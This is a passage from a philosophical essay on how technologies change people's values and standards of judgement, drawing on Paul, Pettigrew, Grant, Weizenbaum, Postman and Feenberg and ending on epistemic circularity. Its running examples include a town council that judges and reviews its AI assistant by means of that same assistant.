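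Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to get a smartphone. She cares about undisturbed company, such as a dinner at which nobody looks away from the table, and about connection, meaning being able to reach people who are elsewhere. Life without the phone would score 8 out of 10 for company and 2 for connection, and life with it would score 4 and 7. She currently gives company a weight of 0.7 and connection a weight of 0.3, so life without the phone scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 overall. After some years with a phone, she would give company a weight of 0.3 and connection a weight of 0.7.

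| | Company | Connection | Earlier Ruth's total | Later Ruth's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the phone | 8 | 2 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| With the phone | 4 | 7 | 4.9 | 6.1 |

Ruth would choose to live without the phone now, but in a few years she would choose to keep it. She is content with her life at both times. A researcher who surveyed people with and without phones might find that nearly everyone was satisfied, but this would not show which group was right.

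The two Ruths agree on every score and disagree only about how much company and connection matter, which is a disagreement about ultimate values. If Ruth had only learned what phones do, the scores would have changed. For example, she might have expected a phone to give her 3 for connection and found that it gave her 7.

### Choosing before the change

The philosopher L. A. Paul examined choices like Ruth's in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She calls an experience transformative if you cannot know what it is like without having it, and if having it changes what you most care about. Her best-known example is a chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it, they love it, and they tell you that no human could understand. Their enthusiasm is hard to use as evidence, because becoming vampires may have given them a vampire's tastes.

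Under standard decision theory, people should estimate how good each outcome would be for them, allow for how likely it is, and choose the option with the best prospects. Paul argues that nobody can do this properly for a transformative experience. Ruth could not fill in the bottom row of the table before she had lived with a phone, and even if she could have, she would not have known whether to use her present weights or her future ones. Paul suggests that people in this position instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

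Ruth can find out more in advance than this suggests. She can count how often her sister looks at a phone during dinner without knowing how it feels to be her sister. This answers Paul's point about the scores but not her point about the weights. Paul's advice about discovery also favours adopting new technology, since anyone who chooses for the sake of discovery will always have a reason to try the new thing. A council would struggle to justify renewing a contract to its residents on the grounds that it wanted to discover what sort of council it would become.

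Many people never face a choice like the vampire's. Ruth might buy a phone for emergencies, then join a group for the parents in her daughter's class, and a year later start reading the news on it in bed. Each step is too small to transform anyone, so she may never think to ask Paul's question.

### Giving past and future selves a say

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), treats a person making a choice as something like a committee of her past, present and future selves. Each self rates the options by its own values, and the person takes a weighted average of the ratings. Ruth would then have to decide how much weight to give each self, but not whose values are correct.

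In the simplest version, the earlier and later Ruth each rate both lives. Let *p* be the weight given to the earlier Ruth's ratings and 1 − *p* the weight given to the later Ruth's.

- Life without the phone scores 6.2*p* + 3.8(1 − *p*) = 3.8 + 2.4*p*.
- Life with the phone scores 4.9*p* + 6.1(1 − *p*) = 6.1 − 1.2*p*.

Life without the phone scores higher only if 3.6*p* is greater than 2.3, so *p* must be more than about 0.64. With equal shares, life with the phone scores 5.5 and life without it scores 5.0. The earlier Ruth needs much more than half because she prefers her own life by only 1.3 points, while the later Ruth prefers hers by 2.3.

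If every year of Ruth's life counted equally, the weighing would almost certainly favour the phone. If she got it at 30 and lived to 80, her earlier self would have 37.5% of the say, and she would have to wait until she was 51 for that share to reach 64%. But Pettigrew gives people considerable freedom to set the shares, and suggests that past selves can earn a say through the sacrifices they made for what came later. The earlier Ruth might have such a claim if she spent twenty years building the friendships that the phone would interrupt.

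Dismissing the earlier Ruth's values just because they came first would assume that people's values always improve. Some people would deny that past selves have any claim on us, and they could point out that nobody thinks a woman of forty should drive trains because she wanted to when she was six. But a six-year-old knows little about trains or herself, while the earlier Ruth was an adult with a considered view about how to live.

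The calculation also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a point means the same on the earlier Ruth's scale as on the later Ruth's. If the later Ruth simply gave more extreme ratings, her preference for the phone could rise to 4.6 points without being any stronger, and the earlier Ruth would then need 78% of the weight. Economists face the same problem when they compare different people's satisfaction. It may be less serious within one life, because Ruth can remember roughly how much she used to mind an interrupted dinner.

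It also seems odd to consult the later Ruth about life without the phone, because she will never exist if Ruth never gets one. The method could instead let only the selves who would live a life rate it. Assuming that Ruth keeps her present values if she refuses the phone, all of those selves give life without it 6.2, while life with it scores between 4.9 and 6.1, so the phone loses whatever the shares. This result is fragile, since one more point for company in the life with the phone would raise the later Ruth's total to 6.4 and let the phone win whenever the earlier Ruth had less than a quarter of the say. Still, the answer depends on who is allowed to rate each life as well as on the shares.

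When both selves rate both lives, a technology can score better simply by changing people more. This is the objection that matters most for dependence. If the phone left Ruth with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, she would prefer it by 4.1 points, and her earlier self would need 76% of the say to outweigh her. A technology that made its users fanatical would score better still. Ruth could prevent this by giving less say to values she acquired in a bad way, but she would first have to know which ways are bad.

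### Changes that answer a real problem

A society whose values never changed would cope badly with new technology. In *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, van de Poel and Kudina (2022) argue that values sometimes need to change, drawing on the American philosopher John Dewey to explain how. They treat values as tools that people use to evaluate situations. People carry these tools over from past experience and largely share them with others. Dewey thought that every end was provisional and could later become a means to something else, so he would not have accepted a fixed list of ultimate values as a standard for judging corruption.

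On their account, a technology begins to change values by creating a situation that people find unsettling before they can say what is wrong. People try to use the values they already have to understand the problem, but these don't quite fit. So they reinterpret an old value or work out a new one, act on it, and see whether the trouble goes away. If the reinterpreted or new value helps many people in many situations, it becomes widely shared.

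In *The Whale and the Reactor*, Winner (1986) recalls one of his students telling him that a term paper would be late because it had crashed. Winner assumed that the argument had collapsed, but the student meant that the computer holding the paper had stopped working. This was a new kind of excuse, and the two of them had to settle whether it was a good one. Winner learned to accept it, and few people would say that this corrupted his values.

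People who depend on a technology sometimes develop values that count against it. For years the internet preserved nearly everything by default. Then this began to harm people, such as a teacher who lost a job over an old Facebook photograph with alcohol bottles in it. Complaints and lawsuits followed, and in 2014 Europeans gained a legal right to have some material about them removed, now known as the right to be forgotten. Van de Poel and Kudina note that the idea had precedents, such as a British law of 1974 that let some criminal convictions lapse. But people who depended heavily on the internet had given new importance to being able to leave the past behind, and they used this value to criticise the internet.

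The best-studied case is Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and a small display, introduced in 2013. Google presented privacy as the wearer's control over their own data. This did not reassure the people around a wearer, who could not tell whether the camera was on, and they grew suspicious of wearers in cinemas, in locker rooms and on dates. In *Ethics from Within* (2019), Kudina and Verbeek examined online discussions of Glass to see how people were working out what privacy meant. Some connected it with the courtesy of not paying close attention to strangers, and others with letting things be forgotten. They already cared about privacy, and Glass led them to notice parts of it that they had rarely needed to put into words.

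This looks much more like learning than like the fox's change of mind. But hardly any of these people depended on Glass, and many were objecting to other people wearing it. The discussions show that people can think well about a value when a technology first threatens it, but they don't show how people think once they have worn the camera for ten years and their employer requires it.

van de Poel and Kudina's account has a related gap. They say that an unsettling situation leads to inquiry only if people feel uneasy about it. Adaptation of the fox's kind removes the unease, so the values most in need of inquiry might be the ones nobody inquires into. They can reply that whether a new value solves a problem depends largely on the outside world, and not only on how people feel. That is a good reply where the problem is polluted water. It is weaker where the problem is whether dinners with friends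 are as good as they were, because much of what has gone wrong consists in people no longer minding.

*Glass Half Empty*, an essay in the UCLA Law Review, attributes some of the hostility to Glass to instinct. It reasons that writing, cameras and email must also have looked like alarming extensions of memory when they were new, and that people adjusted, so it concludes that privacy law should lag behind technology. This is a sensible warning against treating all unease as insight. However, people would have stopped objecting to cameras whether they had learned that cameras were harmless or had merely got used to them. This illustrates why van de Poel, in *Understanding value change*, treats accounts of how values change as relatively independent of accounts of whether they ought to.

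### The Collingridge dilemma

A lawmaker who follows the advice to wait faces a problem that the technology scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a society can easily change or reject it, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

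Kudina and Verbeek extend the dilemma to values. People don't know a technology's effects early on, and by the time they do, the technology may have changed the values by which they judge them. In Ruth's case, an early vote based on largely guessed scores goes against the phone by 6.2 to 4.9, while a late vote based on accurate scores favours it by 6.1 to 3.8. Nobody applies the early weights to the accurate scores unless somebody wrote those weights down.

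Other people's choices can also change what Ruth does without changing her values. Suppose all her friends get phones and she does not. They look at their screens during dinner, so her score for company falls from 8 to 5, and they arrange everything by message, so her score for connection falls from 2 to 1. By her original weights, life without a phone is now worth 3.8 and life with one is still worth 4.9, so she gets a phone. An observer might conclude that she had come to prefer life with phones, but she would still vote to return everyone to the way things were. Her situation fits Collingridge's original dilemma, and the extended one would begin only if she stopped wanting to go back.

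Kudina and Verbeek's remedy is to study people's values when some have begun to encounter a technology but most have not yet settled into it. They describe this as a modest form of anticipation. Such studies would give a later generation a record of what people once thought was at stake, but they cannot show how values will shift afterwards. Glass never provided a test of that, because Google stopped selling the consumer version in 2015, before many people could have come to depend on it.

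### Telling learning from accommodation

Philosophers have proposed several ways to tell whether someone's values have improved or only adapted to what the person can't change. A useful test should distinguish between two people who reach the same values in different ways. Suppose Ruth does get a phone, and her father falls ill in another country. She talks to him every evening for the last year of his life, and comes to think that she had underrated being reachable. Her brother Daniel has to keep his phone on for work. His friends keep theirs on too, they stop having long dinners together, and after a while he says that dinners were overrated. Both siblings' weights have changed from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.3 and 0.7.

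One proposed sign of accommodation is that it reverses easily. On Breakey's reading of Elster, the fox never really stopped wanting the grapes, and would soon admit it if a branch fell within reach. If Daniel loved long dinners again after a fortnight without his phone, that would suggest he had only talked himself out of them. Experiments in which people stop using a technology can look for such reversals. But a lasting preference doesn't prove that someone has learned what is valuable, because former gamblers can crave a casino for years. And Ruth might care less about being reachable after her father dies, without having been wrong to care while he was alive. The test is also hardest to run where dependence is deepest, since Daniel cannot switch off his phone for a fortnight and keep his job.

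Breakey discusses Donald Bruckner's defence of adaptive preferences. Bruckner suggests asking whether people would endorse such a preference if they examined it. Ruth would, but Daniel probably would too, because he would use his new values to judge those same values. In an example of Breakey's, Amy's parents hoped to make a fortune from her talent and forced her to practise tennis relentlessly as a child. As an adult she loves the game, and it would wrong her to stop her playing, but nobody would conclude that her parents had treated her well. Similarly, Daniel's endorsement is a reason to let him live as he likes, but it is hardly evidence that the phone was good for him.

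Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that the problem with adaptive preferences is covert influence, where the explanation of a preference is hidden from the person who has it. This suggests telling Daniel why he changed his mind and seeing whether he changes it back. If he does, his new preference depended on not knowing its cause. But he might accept the explanation and keep the preference anyway. Good changes can also have hidden causes. Someone who has grown more patient after years of caring for a parent may not know why.

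van de Poel and Kudina's account points to the inquiry that led to the change. Ruth felt a conflict and thought about it, while Daniel drifted. This separates the two better than the other tests do, but inquiry can also be a way of making oneself feel better. Daniel might spend a whole Sunday thinking about dinners and still reach the conclusion that hurts least.

It may help more to ask whether the reasons people give would still count if they were free to go back. Ruth's would. Even if phones vanished tomorrow, those conversations would still have been worth a great deal to her and her father, and her earlier self, who loved him too, could have understood why. Daniel's reason, that everyone has a phone now, explains why he can't have the dinners but has no bearing on whether they were worth having. The test will sometimes be too strict. If Paul is right, people can learn things from an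 experience that they could never have explained to themselves beforehand, so someone who fails the test may still have learned something.

Accommodation can also show in what people believe about the life they gave up. The fox not only stopped wanting the grapes but also said they were sour, which someone with a ladder could have checked. If Daniel wrote in his diary that the dinners were the best part of his week, and now remembers them as dull, he has probably changed his judgement of them to suit his new values. Ruth can say that her old dinners were wonderful and that she has since found something she values more. The council that now prizes preparation could compare what members say about open argument today with what its old minutes show that open argument achieved. A council that has had the assistant since its first meeting can't make this comparison, because it has no minutes from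 before.

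## Standards of judgement that come from the technology

Suppose the council of the newly built town has learned from its assistant that good deliberation means covering every consideration and finishing on time. The assistant does both very well. When members review its contract, they judge it by these standards and give it high marks, as they were always likely to do.

George Grant believed that modern societies' standards and their machines came from the same way of thinking. He did not believe that these societies had copied their standards from a particular machine. In *Thinking about Technology*, Grant (1987) argued for this view by critically analysing a remark he had heard from a computer scientist: "The computer does not impose on us the ways it should be used."

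The scientist wanted to reassure people who felt that computers were managing them. He meant that computers are tools and that people decide whether to use them well or badly. Grant agrees that this sounds like common sense. He also insists that nobody should discuss technology without acknowledging that the hopes behind it, such as an end to hunger and disease, are just. But he thinks the remark is wrong in three places.

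### "Does not impose" and "the ways"

The first is "does not impose". A computer depends on mines, factories, chemists and modern science, and modern science has its own idea of what it is to know something. It holds that people know a thing when they have treated it as an object and questioned it until they can explain why it is as it is. A hydrologist knows a river in this way if she can say how high it will stand at the bridge after two days of rain. A monk who has sat beside it every morning for thirty years may also know it, but not in a way that helps anyone build a dam. Schools teach and examine the hydrologist's kind of knowledge, and most people assume it is the only kind. Grant calls such inherited assumptions a civilisation's "destiny". Because people don't choose their destiny, he concludes that a machine which depends on one does impose on them.

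This shows only that computers have preconditions. A violin requires sheep gut and centuries of woodworking, but nobody thinks it imposes these on the violinist. To show more than that, Grant needs the rest of the sentence.

Grant's point about "the ways" is more concrete. Schools in his day had begun to keep computer records of each child's "skills" and "behavior". Storing a fact about a child means putting it into a category, and whatever fits no category is left out. Grant inferred that computers speed up a process that makes people and places more alike. Cars had already had this effect in Canada. Canadians wanted them because, like Americans, they had long distances to cover, and the cars helped tie Canada's economy and politics to those of the United States. Grant accepts that strict regulation can keep motorways out of city centres, but he denies that this would make the car a neutral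 instrument, because societies full of cars come to resemble one another.

Most philosophers of technology would accept some version of this. But a technology can have large effects on people who are still able to judge those effects. A Canadian in 1970 could see what cars had done to the country and be for or against it.

### What "should" has come to mean

Grant's most original claim is that modern standards of justice came from the same account of reason that produced computers. The computer scientist, in using the word "should", had supposed that people can apply standards of justice to computers from outside. The standards Grant has in mind are those of liberal capitalism, Marxist communism and national socialism, the three political philosophies that competed in the twentieth century. He thinks people who argue over which of these should govern the use of computers are arguing within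 a single way of thinking.

"Should" once expressed a debt. Grant quotes Chaucer's "by that feyth I shal to god and yow", where "shal" means "owe". Someone who owes such a debt owes it whatever they want. According to Grant, modern people always hear "should" with an "if" attached, so that what someone should do depends on what they want. For example, a council might be told that it should hold its meetings in public if it wants residents to trust it. If a consultant then finds that residents trust closed councils just as much, that reason disappears. The finding would not matter to a member who thinks the council simply owes residents open meetings.

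Grant thinks modern people understand goodness as the free creation of a richer life, which they often call "quality of life", and treat other people's claims as contracts that limit this creation for the time being. He doesn't call this outlook nihilism, because modern people obviously think some things good, such as sexual freedom and scientific discovery.

1. Computers depend on an account of reason that treats things as objects to question and use.
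2. Modern standards of justice come from the same account.
3. These standards make every obligation conditional on what people want to create.
4. So when modern people judge a technology, they apply a standard that shares its assumptions, and they almost always decide in favour of more technology.

Grant writes that in practical deliberation our judgement "acts rather like a mirror", because it reflects the assumptions of the technology under discussion. He states the second premise without trying to prove it. He says a proof would need a detailed history of the modern West and of how philosophers from Descartes to Nietzsche connected science with justice.

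### The recombinant DNA debate

Grant's main example is the argument over recombinant DNA in the 1970s, when biologists had learned to join genetic material from different organisms. Grant argues that people who felt uneasy about this could talk only about immediate dangers, so scientists won the argument once they had shown how to contain those dangers. Some opponents suspected that the research might deprive human beings of something good in the long run. But they shared its supporters' ideas, such as "the progress of knowledge" and "human beings making their own future". They could not use these ideas against the research, and any other language sounded like an irrational refusal of science.

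In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up recombinant DNA research at Harvard and appointed a panel of residents to consider whether it endangered public health. Early in 1977 the panel recommended that the research go ahead with extra precautions.

But some critics raised more than the dangers. In a 1976 letter to the journal *Science*, the biochemist Erwin Chargaff asked whether scientists had the right to interfere irreversibly with what evolution had taken millions of years to produce. So it was possible to object in other terms, and a well-known scientist did so in a leading journal. Grant could answer that this made no difference, since the official rules dealt with containment. That is largely true, but perhaps people listened to Chargaff and found his objection weak. Since 1982 diabetics have injected insulin made by modified bacteria, and few people now wish that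 the research had stopped. But Grant would expect people with modern standards to be pleased about the insulin, so their satisfaction isn't evidence for either his explanation or the simpler one that people found the objection weak.

### The viewer who switches off an injustice

Grant's argument covers four centuries, and it leaves unclear how any particular person comes to treat every "should" as depending on an "if". Sentesy suggests an answer with the example of a man watching television. He sees an injustice on the news and feels that he ought to do something, but he can't do anything about it through the television. To help, he would have to stop watching and pick up a telephone or leave the house, which is much harder than changing the channel.

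Television lets a viewer make an injustice vanish from his sight, but it also stops him from responding to it directly. If he saw somebody being beaten on the far side of a car park, he could intervene, stand and watch, or run away, but he could not make the beating vanish. If he ran, he would know that he was leaving a situation he still ought to respond to. Sentesy thinks that watching injustice on television will shape the viewer's character over the years.

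Sentesy then extends the point from televisions to tools in general. People throw away a broken toaster without remorse because they owe it nothing. Many people who eat meat would be unwilling to kill a chicken, because they can see that it has a life and purposes of its own. Someone who spends all day among things that exist only to be used may begin to see the rest of the world that way, and to call rivers and animals "resources". Such a person will think that things have whatever value people choose to give them. Sentesy calls this subjective valuation, and it is close to what Grant meant by an obligation with an "if" attached. Living among tools might therefore affect people's moral judgement even if the tools themselves are morally neutral.

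Sentesy plausibly explains how a habit could form but offers no evidence that it does. People avoided obligations long before the remote control. In the parable of the Good Samaritan, the priest and the Levite pass the injured man on the other side of the road. The man with the television also learns of injustices that he would otherwise never have heard about, and he may sometimes send money. Sentesy treats this as accidental to the nature of television, but any assessment of whether television makes people more or less responsive to injustice has to include it. People also sometimes feel that they owe something to their tools, as when they are reluctant to throw out a grandfather's watch.

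### Weizenbaum on indispensable systems

Joseph Weizenbaum reached similar conclusions as a computer scientist. In the 1960s, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979) recounts that some people hailed it as the beginning of automated psychotherapy. Their reaction astounded Weizenbaum, and he spent much of his later career asking why people were so ready to hand such work to a machine.

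In the passage Carr quotes, Weizenbaum claims that a computer can become indispensable to the institution that adopts it. He had already explained how this happens in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972). Teams of programmers build a large system over many years, and most of them have left by the time it is in use, so nobody understands the whole system. Since any substantial change might break it, people add to it but rarely revise it. They can't abandon it either, because too many people depend on it.

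An old computer system can contain rules and criteria that nobody knows explicitly, and these can shape people's judgement. People filter the culture they pass on, because each generation has to learn it afresh and loses some of it. Weizenbaum feared that computer systems would preserve their criteria without this filtering. Suppose a town's housing system gives extra points to applicants with a local employer, because a committee thought this sensible thirty years ago. Officials who have never used another system may come to think that working for a local employer is part of what makes an applicant deserving. Better tools for reading and rewriting old programs would reduce this danger only if somebody thought to ask about the extra points.

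Weizenbaum also worried about responsibility. His father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written", but Weizenbaum could at least read what was written, imagine its author and disagree. He thought nobody could do this with the systems the Pentagon used to choose targets in Vietnam, because they had no real author.

### Calculation in place of judgement

His other claim is that calculation displaces judgement. His 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, separates deciding from choosing. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises deciding as a computational activity that someone could eventually program, and choice as the product of judgement. The housing system decides which family comes next on the list, but it cannot choose whether a family's need should count for more than its years of waiting. If the system runs for long enough, people may forget there was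 ever a choice.

Weizenbaum based his case on how computers reach judgements, not on whether they can. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, quotes him as saying that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may even get some of them right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Berry traces the contrast between judging and calculating to the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who wrote of American policy makers that they "did not judge; they calculated".

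In the 1972 article, Weizenbaum described the effect on public debate. An ordinary person asks of a new system "is it good?", but in a technical culture the question becomes "will it work?" When someone asks whether we need huge data banks, experts reply with ways to make them safe. Grant's account of the DNA debate is very similar. A University of St Andrews lecture slide, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, summarises an example from Weizenbaum's book of the same name. Some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but did not think moral opposition was enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines instead.

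Weizenbaum was more hopeful than Grant, since he thought that people with enough courage could refuse to let technology set their questions. But Angus points out two gaps in his case. Weizenbaum doesn't explain why people keep choosing calculation, and he gives no positive account of judgement. The second gap is serious because, if judgement is only whatever calculation leaves out, its defenders will have to narrow their definition each time a computer does something new. Grant's explanation for why people keep choosing calculation is the inherited account of reason. Angus mentions a rival explanation from the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists who thought that buying and selling taught people to reduce everything to numbers. If they were right, someone who wanted to restore judgement would do better to start with markets than with computers or the philosophy of science.

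### A culture that takes its authority from technology

Postman describes the same change across a whole culture, that of the United States. He argues that a technological outlook and a traditional one coexisted there in the nineteenth century. Mark Twain described the spindles and looms of a cotton mill with delight and lost a lot of money on inventions, but he also wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, which Postman reads as a celebration of life before machines. As long as both outlooks survived, Americans could use one to criticise the other.

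Under what Postman calls Technopoly, the traditional outlook disappears without being banned. Words such as "family", "privacy" and "truth" take on meanings that suit the technology, and the alternatives become "invisible and therefore irrelevant". The culture then "seeks its authorization in technology", as earlier cultures sought theirs in scripture.

Postman chooses the autumn of 1910 as a symbolic starting point. American railways had asked a federal commission to let them raise freight rates, and the lawyer Louis Brandeis argued that they could instead save money through "scientific management". The hearings made the engineer Frederick Taylor's methods famous. According to Postman, Taylor's 1911 book contains the assumptions that efficiency is the main goal of work and thought, that technical calculation is always better than human judgement, and that what people can't measure either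 doesn't exist or has no value. Taylor meant his system for factories, but others soon tried to apply it to the law, the home, the church and education.

When Postman became a university administrator, he found that people accepted almost any explanation that began with "The computer has determined". He thought these words had the same effect as "It is God's will", and he admits that he sometimes used them himself when he was cornered. He says nobody ever answered "garbage in, garbage out".

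The story is funny and probably true, but it is not enough to support Postman's argument. A student who hears that the computer has put her in the wrong class may think this unfair but give up because she sees no way to appeal. She would have kept her standard of fairness and lost only the power to act on it. Postman also says that people who no longer feel bound by a religious tradition "make no moral decisions, only practical ones". But when he published this in 1992, Americans were fighting elections over abortion, and few on either side regarded it as a practical matter.

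### Whether a shared origin makes a standard biased

All of these writers suspect that modern standards favour modern technology, but only Grant tries to explain why they must. His explanation depends on the second premise, but a standard is not biased towards a technology just because the two share an origin. Grant himself mentions the osprey, which was dying out because chemicals had damaged its eggs. To work out what the chemicals were doing, scientists used the same chemistry that other scientists had used to make them.

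A defender of Grant can answer that a shared origin matters when it leaves two things with the same gap. A coroner who trained at the same medical school as a surgeon can still discover that the surgeon was drunk when a patient died. But if the school never taught anyone about infection, the surgeon will cause infections and the coroner will miss them. Modern science can measure damage to birds' eggs, so people using modern standards can recognise it. Grant's complaint is that they can't use those standards to recognise the wrong of failing to give something its due when nobody's quality of life suffers.

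The argument depends on whether modern standards really have this gap, and there is good evidence that some do not. Immanuel Kant, a modern thinker who admired Newton, distinguished commands that hold only if you want something from commands that hold whatever you want. He thought that morality consisted of the second kind. Grant knew this well, since he had begun as a sort of Kantian liberal, according to Martin (1989), in *Justice in the Thought of George Grant*. Bunn (2025), in *Sacrificing Liberty*, adds two examples from the liberal tradition. Adam Smith thought that people perfect their nature by combining sympathy with self-command, and in 2002 Francis Fukuyama opposed some new biotechnologies because they would alter the human nature on which equality rests. Bunn concludes that liberals had principles that could limit technology but neglected them.

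Bunn expects Grant to reply that these principles could not survive once liberals had made freedom the highest good. That may be true, but it is a claim about which principles prevailed, and historians could check it. Grant's essay also suggests that when modern people use "should" without an "if", they are only repeating a word left over from an older world. This reply is less satisfactory because if every counterexample is treated as a leftover, no evidence could count against the theory.

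The link between technology and modern justice is also looser in Grant's own work than the essay implies. Memorial University's *Why does George Grant advance two distinct criticisms of modernity* distinguishes his criticism of technology from his criticism of the modern idea of freedom, and notes that the relation between them is not immediately clear. According to Martin, Grant was writing about the conflict over freedom in the 1950s, but technology became a major concern for him only in the 1960s. A reader can therefore agree that modern people no longer recognise unconditional obligations but doubt that computers have much to do with it.

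### Technologies that people have refused

If our standards of judgement mirror our technology, societies should hardly ever reject a technology on moral grounds. First Things' *Technological tangles* draws this conclusion from Grant's work and cites human cloning as a debate whose outcome is settled in advance. But in 1998 the Council of Europe opened for signature a treaty that forbids human cloning because it would treat people as instruments and violate their dignity, rather than because of specifiable dangers. The year before, more than a hundred countries had signed a treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which the scientists Weizenbaum describes had once proposed as an improvement on bombing.

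Grant wrote only that the outcome is "almost inevitably" more technology, so a few bans do not refute him. He could also cite the landmine treaty, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia, so their support for the ban was evidently conditional. Nobody depended on cloning, and no hospital or industry would have had to close without it. The cloning ban therefore shows that people can judge a technology before they need it, which most of the critics in this debate would accept.

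Toronto is a harder case for Grant. In 1971 the premier of Ontario, Bill Davis, stopped an expressway that would have cut through the city's neighbourhoods, saying that a transport system ought to serve people and not cars. Many of the residents who had fought the road drove cars. Grant himself hopes in his essay that Toronto will win more victories of this kind. A defender might fairly reply that Toronto refused one road without ever considering giving up the car, and that standards that come from technology distort only the larger judgement. But this reply makes the theory matter less in practice, because towns seldom vote on technology as a whole. A council deciding whether to keep its assistant is in much the same position as Toronto was with its expressway.

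### Whether technology has one essence

Grant writes about "technology" as if it were one thing with one character, as did the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, whom he greatly admired. In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, Feenberg criticizes Heidegger and others for this. He argues that a description broad enough to fit every modern technology is too abstract to be very informative about any of them, and that Heidegger's was so broad that it did not distinguish electricity from atom bombs.

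Feenberg's main evidence is what people did with computer networks. Engineers designed the French Teletel system and the internet to distribute data, but users wanted to talk to each other and soon filled both networks with messages the designers thought trivial or offensive. Designers then changed the systems to suit the users. In 1995 Feenberg studied an online group for people with ALS, an incurable disease that gradually paralyses them. About five hundred patients and carers read it, and a few dozen wrote regularly. They discussed dying and sex with a frankness that might have been impossible face to face, and they drew up a list of priorities for the national ALS society. These people used the computer for their own purposes, and it is hard to see how it had made them more alike.

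Feenberg concedes part of Grant's case. He agrees that technology is not neutral and that all technical action has a common core, which is taking a thing out of its surroundings and keeping only its useful properties. Someone who makes a wheel from a tree trunk keeps the roundness and loses the shade. The school computer that kept a child's "skills" and dropped the rest did much the same, so Grant could rest his argument on this core and give up the larger claims about essence. But Feenberg finds the core in every society, including those that had wheels and no modern science, so it can't explain why modern people in particular should be unable to judge what they make. He thinks that depends on how people design a technology and who has a say in the design, both of which can change.

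### How Grant could see the circle

Grant ends by describing a "tightening circle", in which people need to understand technological civilisation just when its success has made them doubt that such understanding is possible. But nobody would notice this circle if everybody judged technology by its own assumptions, so Grant's essay is evidence that not everybody does.

Grant could answer that he noticed it because he had learned to think differently. Cordner (2025) traces this way of thinking to practices of contemplation that Grant took from Plato and from the French philosopher Simone Weil, who taught people to attend to things without wanting to use them. Martin similarly finds that Grant, in his last book, judged the modern world from a belief in "God as Goodness". Anyone with access to an older standard can therefore get outside the circle. Grant can accept this because he described the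 circle as tightening, not closed. But he then has to weaken the fourth step of his argument from a claim about what modern people are able to think to a claim about which reasons carry weight in public.

The weaker claim could still be true and important. Suppose one member of the new town's council grew up elsewhere and believes that neighbours owe each other a hearing, however long the meeting lasts. She can see what is missing from the review of the assistant. Her colleagues find her sentimental and outvote her. Grant's critics responded to him in much the same way. Martin reports that the diplomat John Holmes thought his vision nostalgic and the philosopher Roland Puccetti assigned him to the "Mausoleum" tradition of philosophy.

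Grant predicted that people would hear any older language as irrational. If people dismiss an argument made in that language, this doesn't prove him right, because they also dismiss arguments for being bad. Nor would an older standard be correct just because it came from outside the technology. Plato's standards didn't come from modern science, but he lived in a city that took slavery for granted, and anyone who wants to judge computers by his standards has to ask what else he might have missed.

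## Epistemic circularity: using a technology to assess itself

Suppose the new town's council comes to accept its dissenting member's view that neighbours owe each other a hearing. It wants to know whether it has given residents one, so the clerk asks the assistant to review three years of minutes, which the assistant itself wrote. The report is favourable, but if the minutes omit a resident who waited two hours and never got to speak, the report will omit her too. The council did not get its standard from the technology, but it has used the technology to apply it.

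Epistemic circularity means relying on a source of belief to show that the same source is reliable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid compared it to settling doubts about a man's honesty by asking him.

*Epistemic Circularity* (Alston 1986) distinguishes epistemic circularity from the cruder mistake of including a conclusion among its own premises. The assistant's report only lists who spoke at which meeting, and does not include the claim that the assistant keeps accurate minutes. But any member who accepts the list is relying on the minutes, and if a colleague kept asking why she believed it, she would eventually have to answer that the assistant is reliable. A colleague who doubted that from the start would have no reason to accept the list.

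### A gauge that checks itself

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel published the best-known example in 2000. In it, a driver named Roxanne has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works, although it does. Each day she looks at the gauge and reasons as follows.

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. So the tank is full.
3. So the gauge was right today.

The readings vary, but Roxanne always reaches the third step. After ten days she credits the gauge with a perfect record and concludes that it is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and most agree that she has learned nothing about the gauge.

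It is harder to say which step is wrong. Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Since the gauge works, a reliabilist has to say that Roxanne is justified in believing the tank is full, and the rest of her reasoning seems to follow. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem also affects any other theory that lets people learn from a source before they know it is reliable, because they can then use what they have learned to support its reliability. But if people must always know first that a source is reliable, they need a second source to establish that, a third to establish that the second is reliable, and so on. Philosophers therefore seem to have to choose between accepting knowledge that comes too easily and denying that people know anything.

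Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* offers a diagnosis that avoids some of this difficulty. Roxanne knew before she started that no reading could count against the gauge, because she would use each reading to decide how much fuel there was. Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation, and argues that an investigation that cannot undermine a conclusion cannot support it either. He compares it to a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully if he is one, and to invent convincing ones if he is not. The king will hear the same sort of stories either way, so he learns nothing from them, even if they are all true.

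Roxanne would learn more from a dipstick in the tank than from a thousand gauge readings, because the dipstick could show a different level from the gauge. The council's review falls between these two cases. The minutes might have recorded that the chair kept cutting residents off, which would have made the report unfavourable to the council, but reviewing them could never have revealed that they leave people out.

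### Perception and memory have the same problem

A defender of the assistant can reply that people are in Roxanne's position with their own eyes. Alston imagines someone who believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. A friend who checks by looking also relies on eyesight, and if a camera records the scene, somebody still has to look at the photograph. Arguing that the senses must be reliable because they allow successful predictions is also circular, since people use their senses to find out whether a prediction succeeded.

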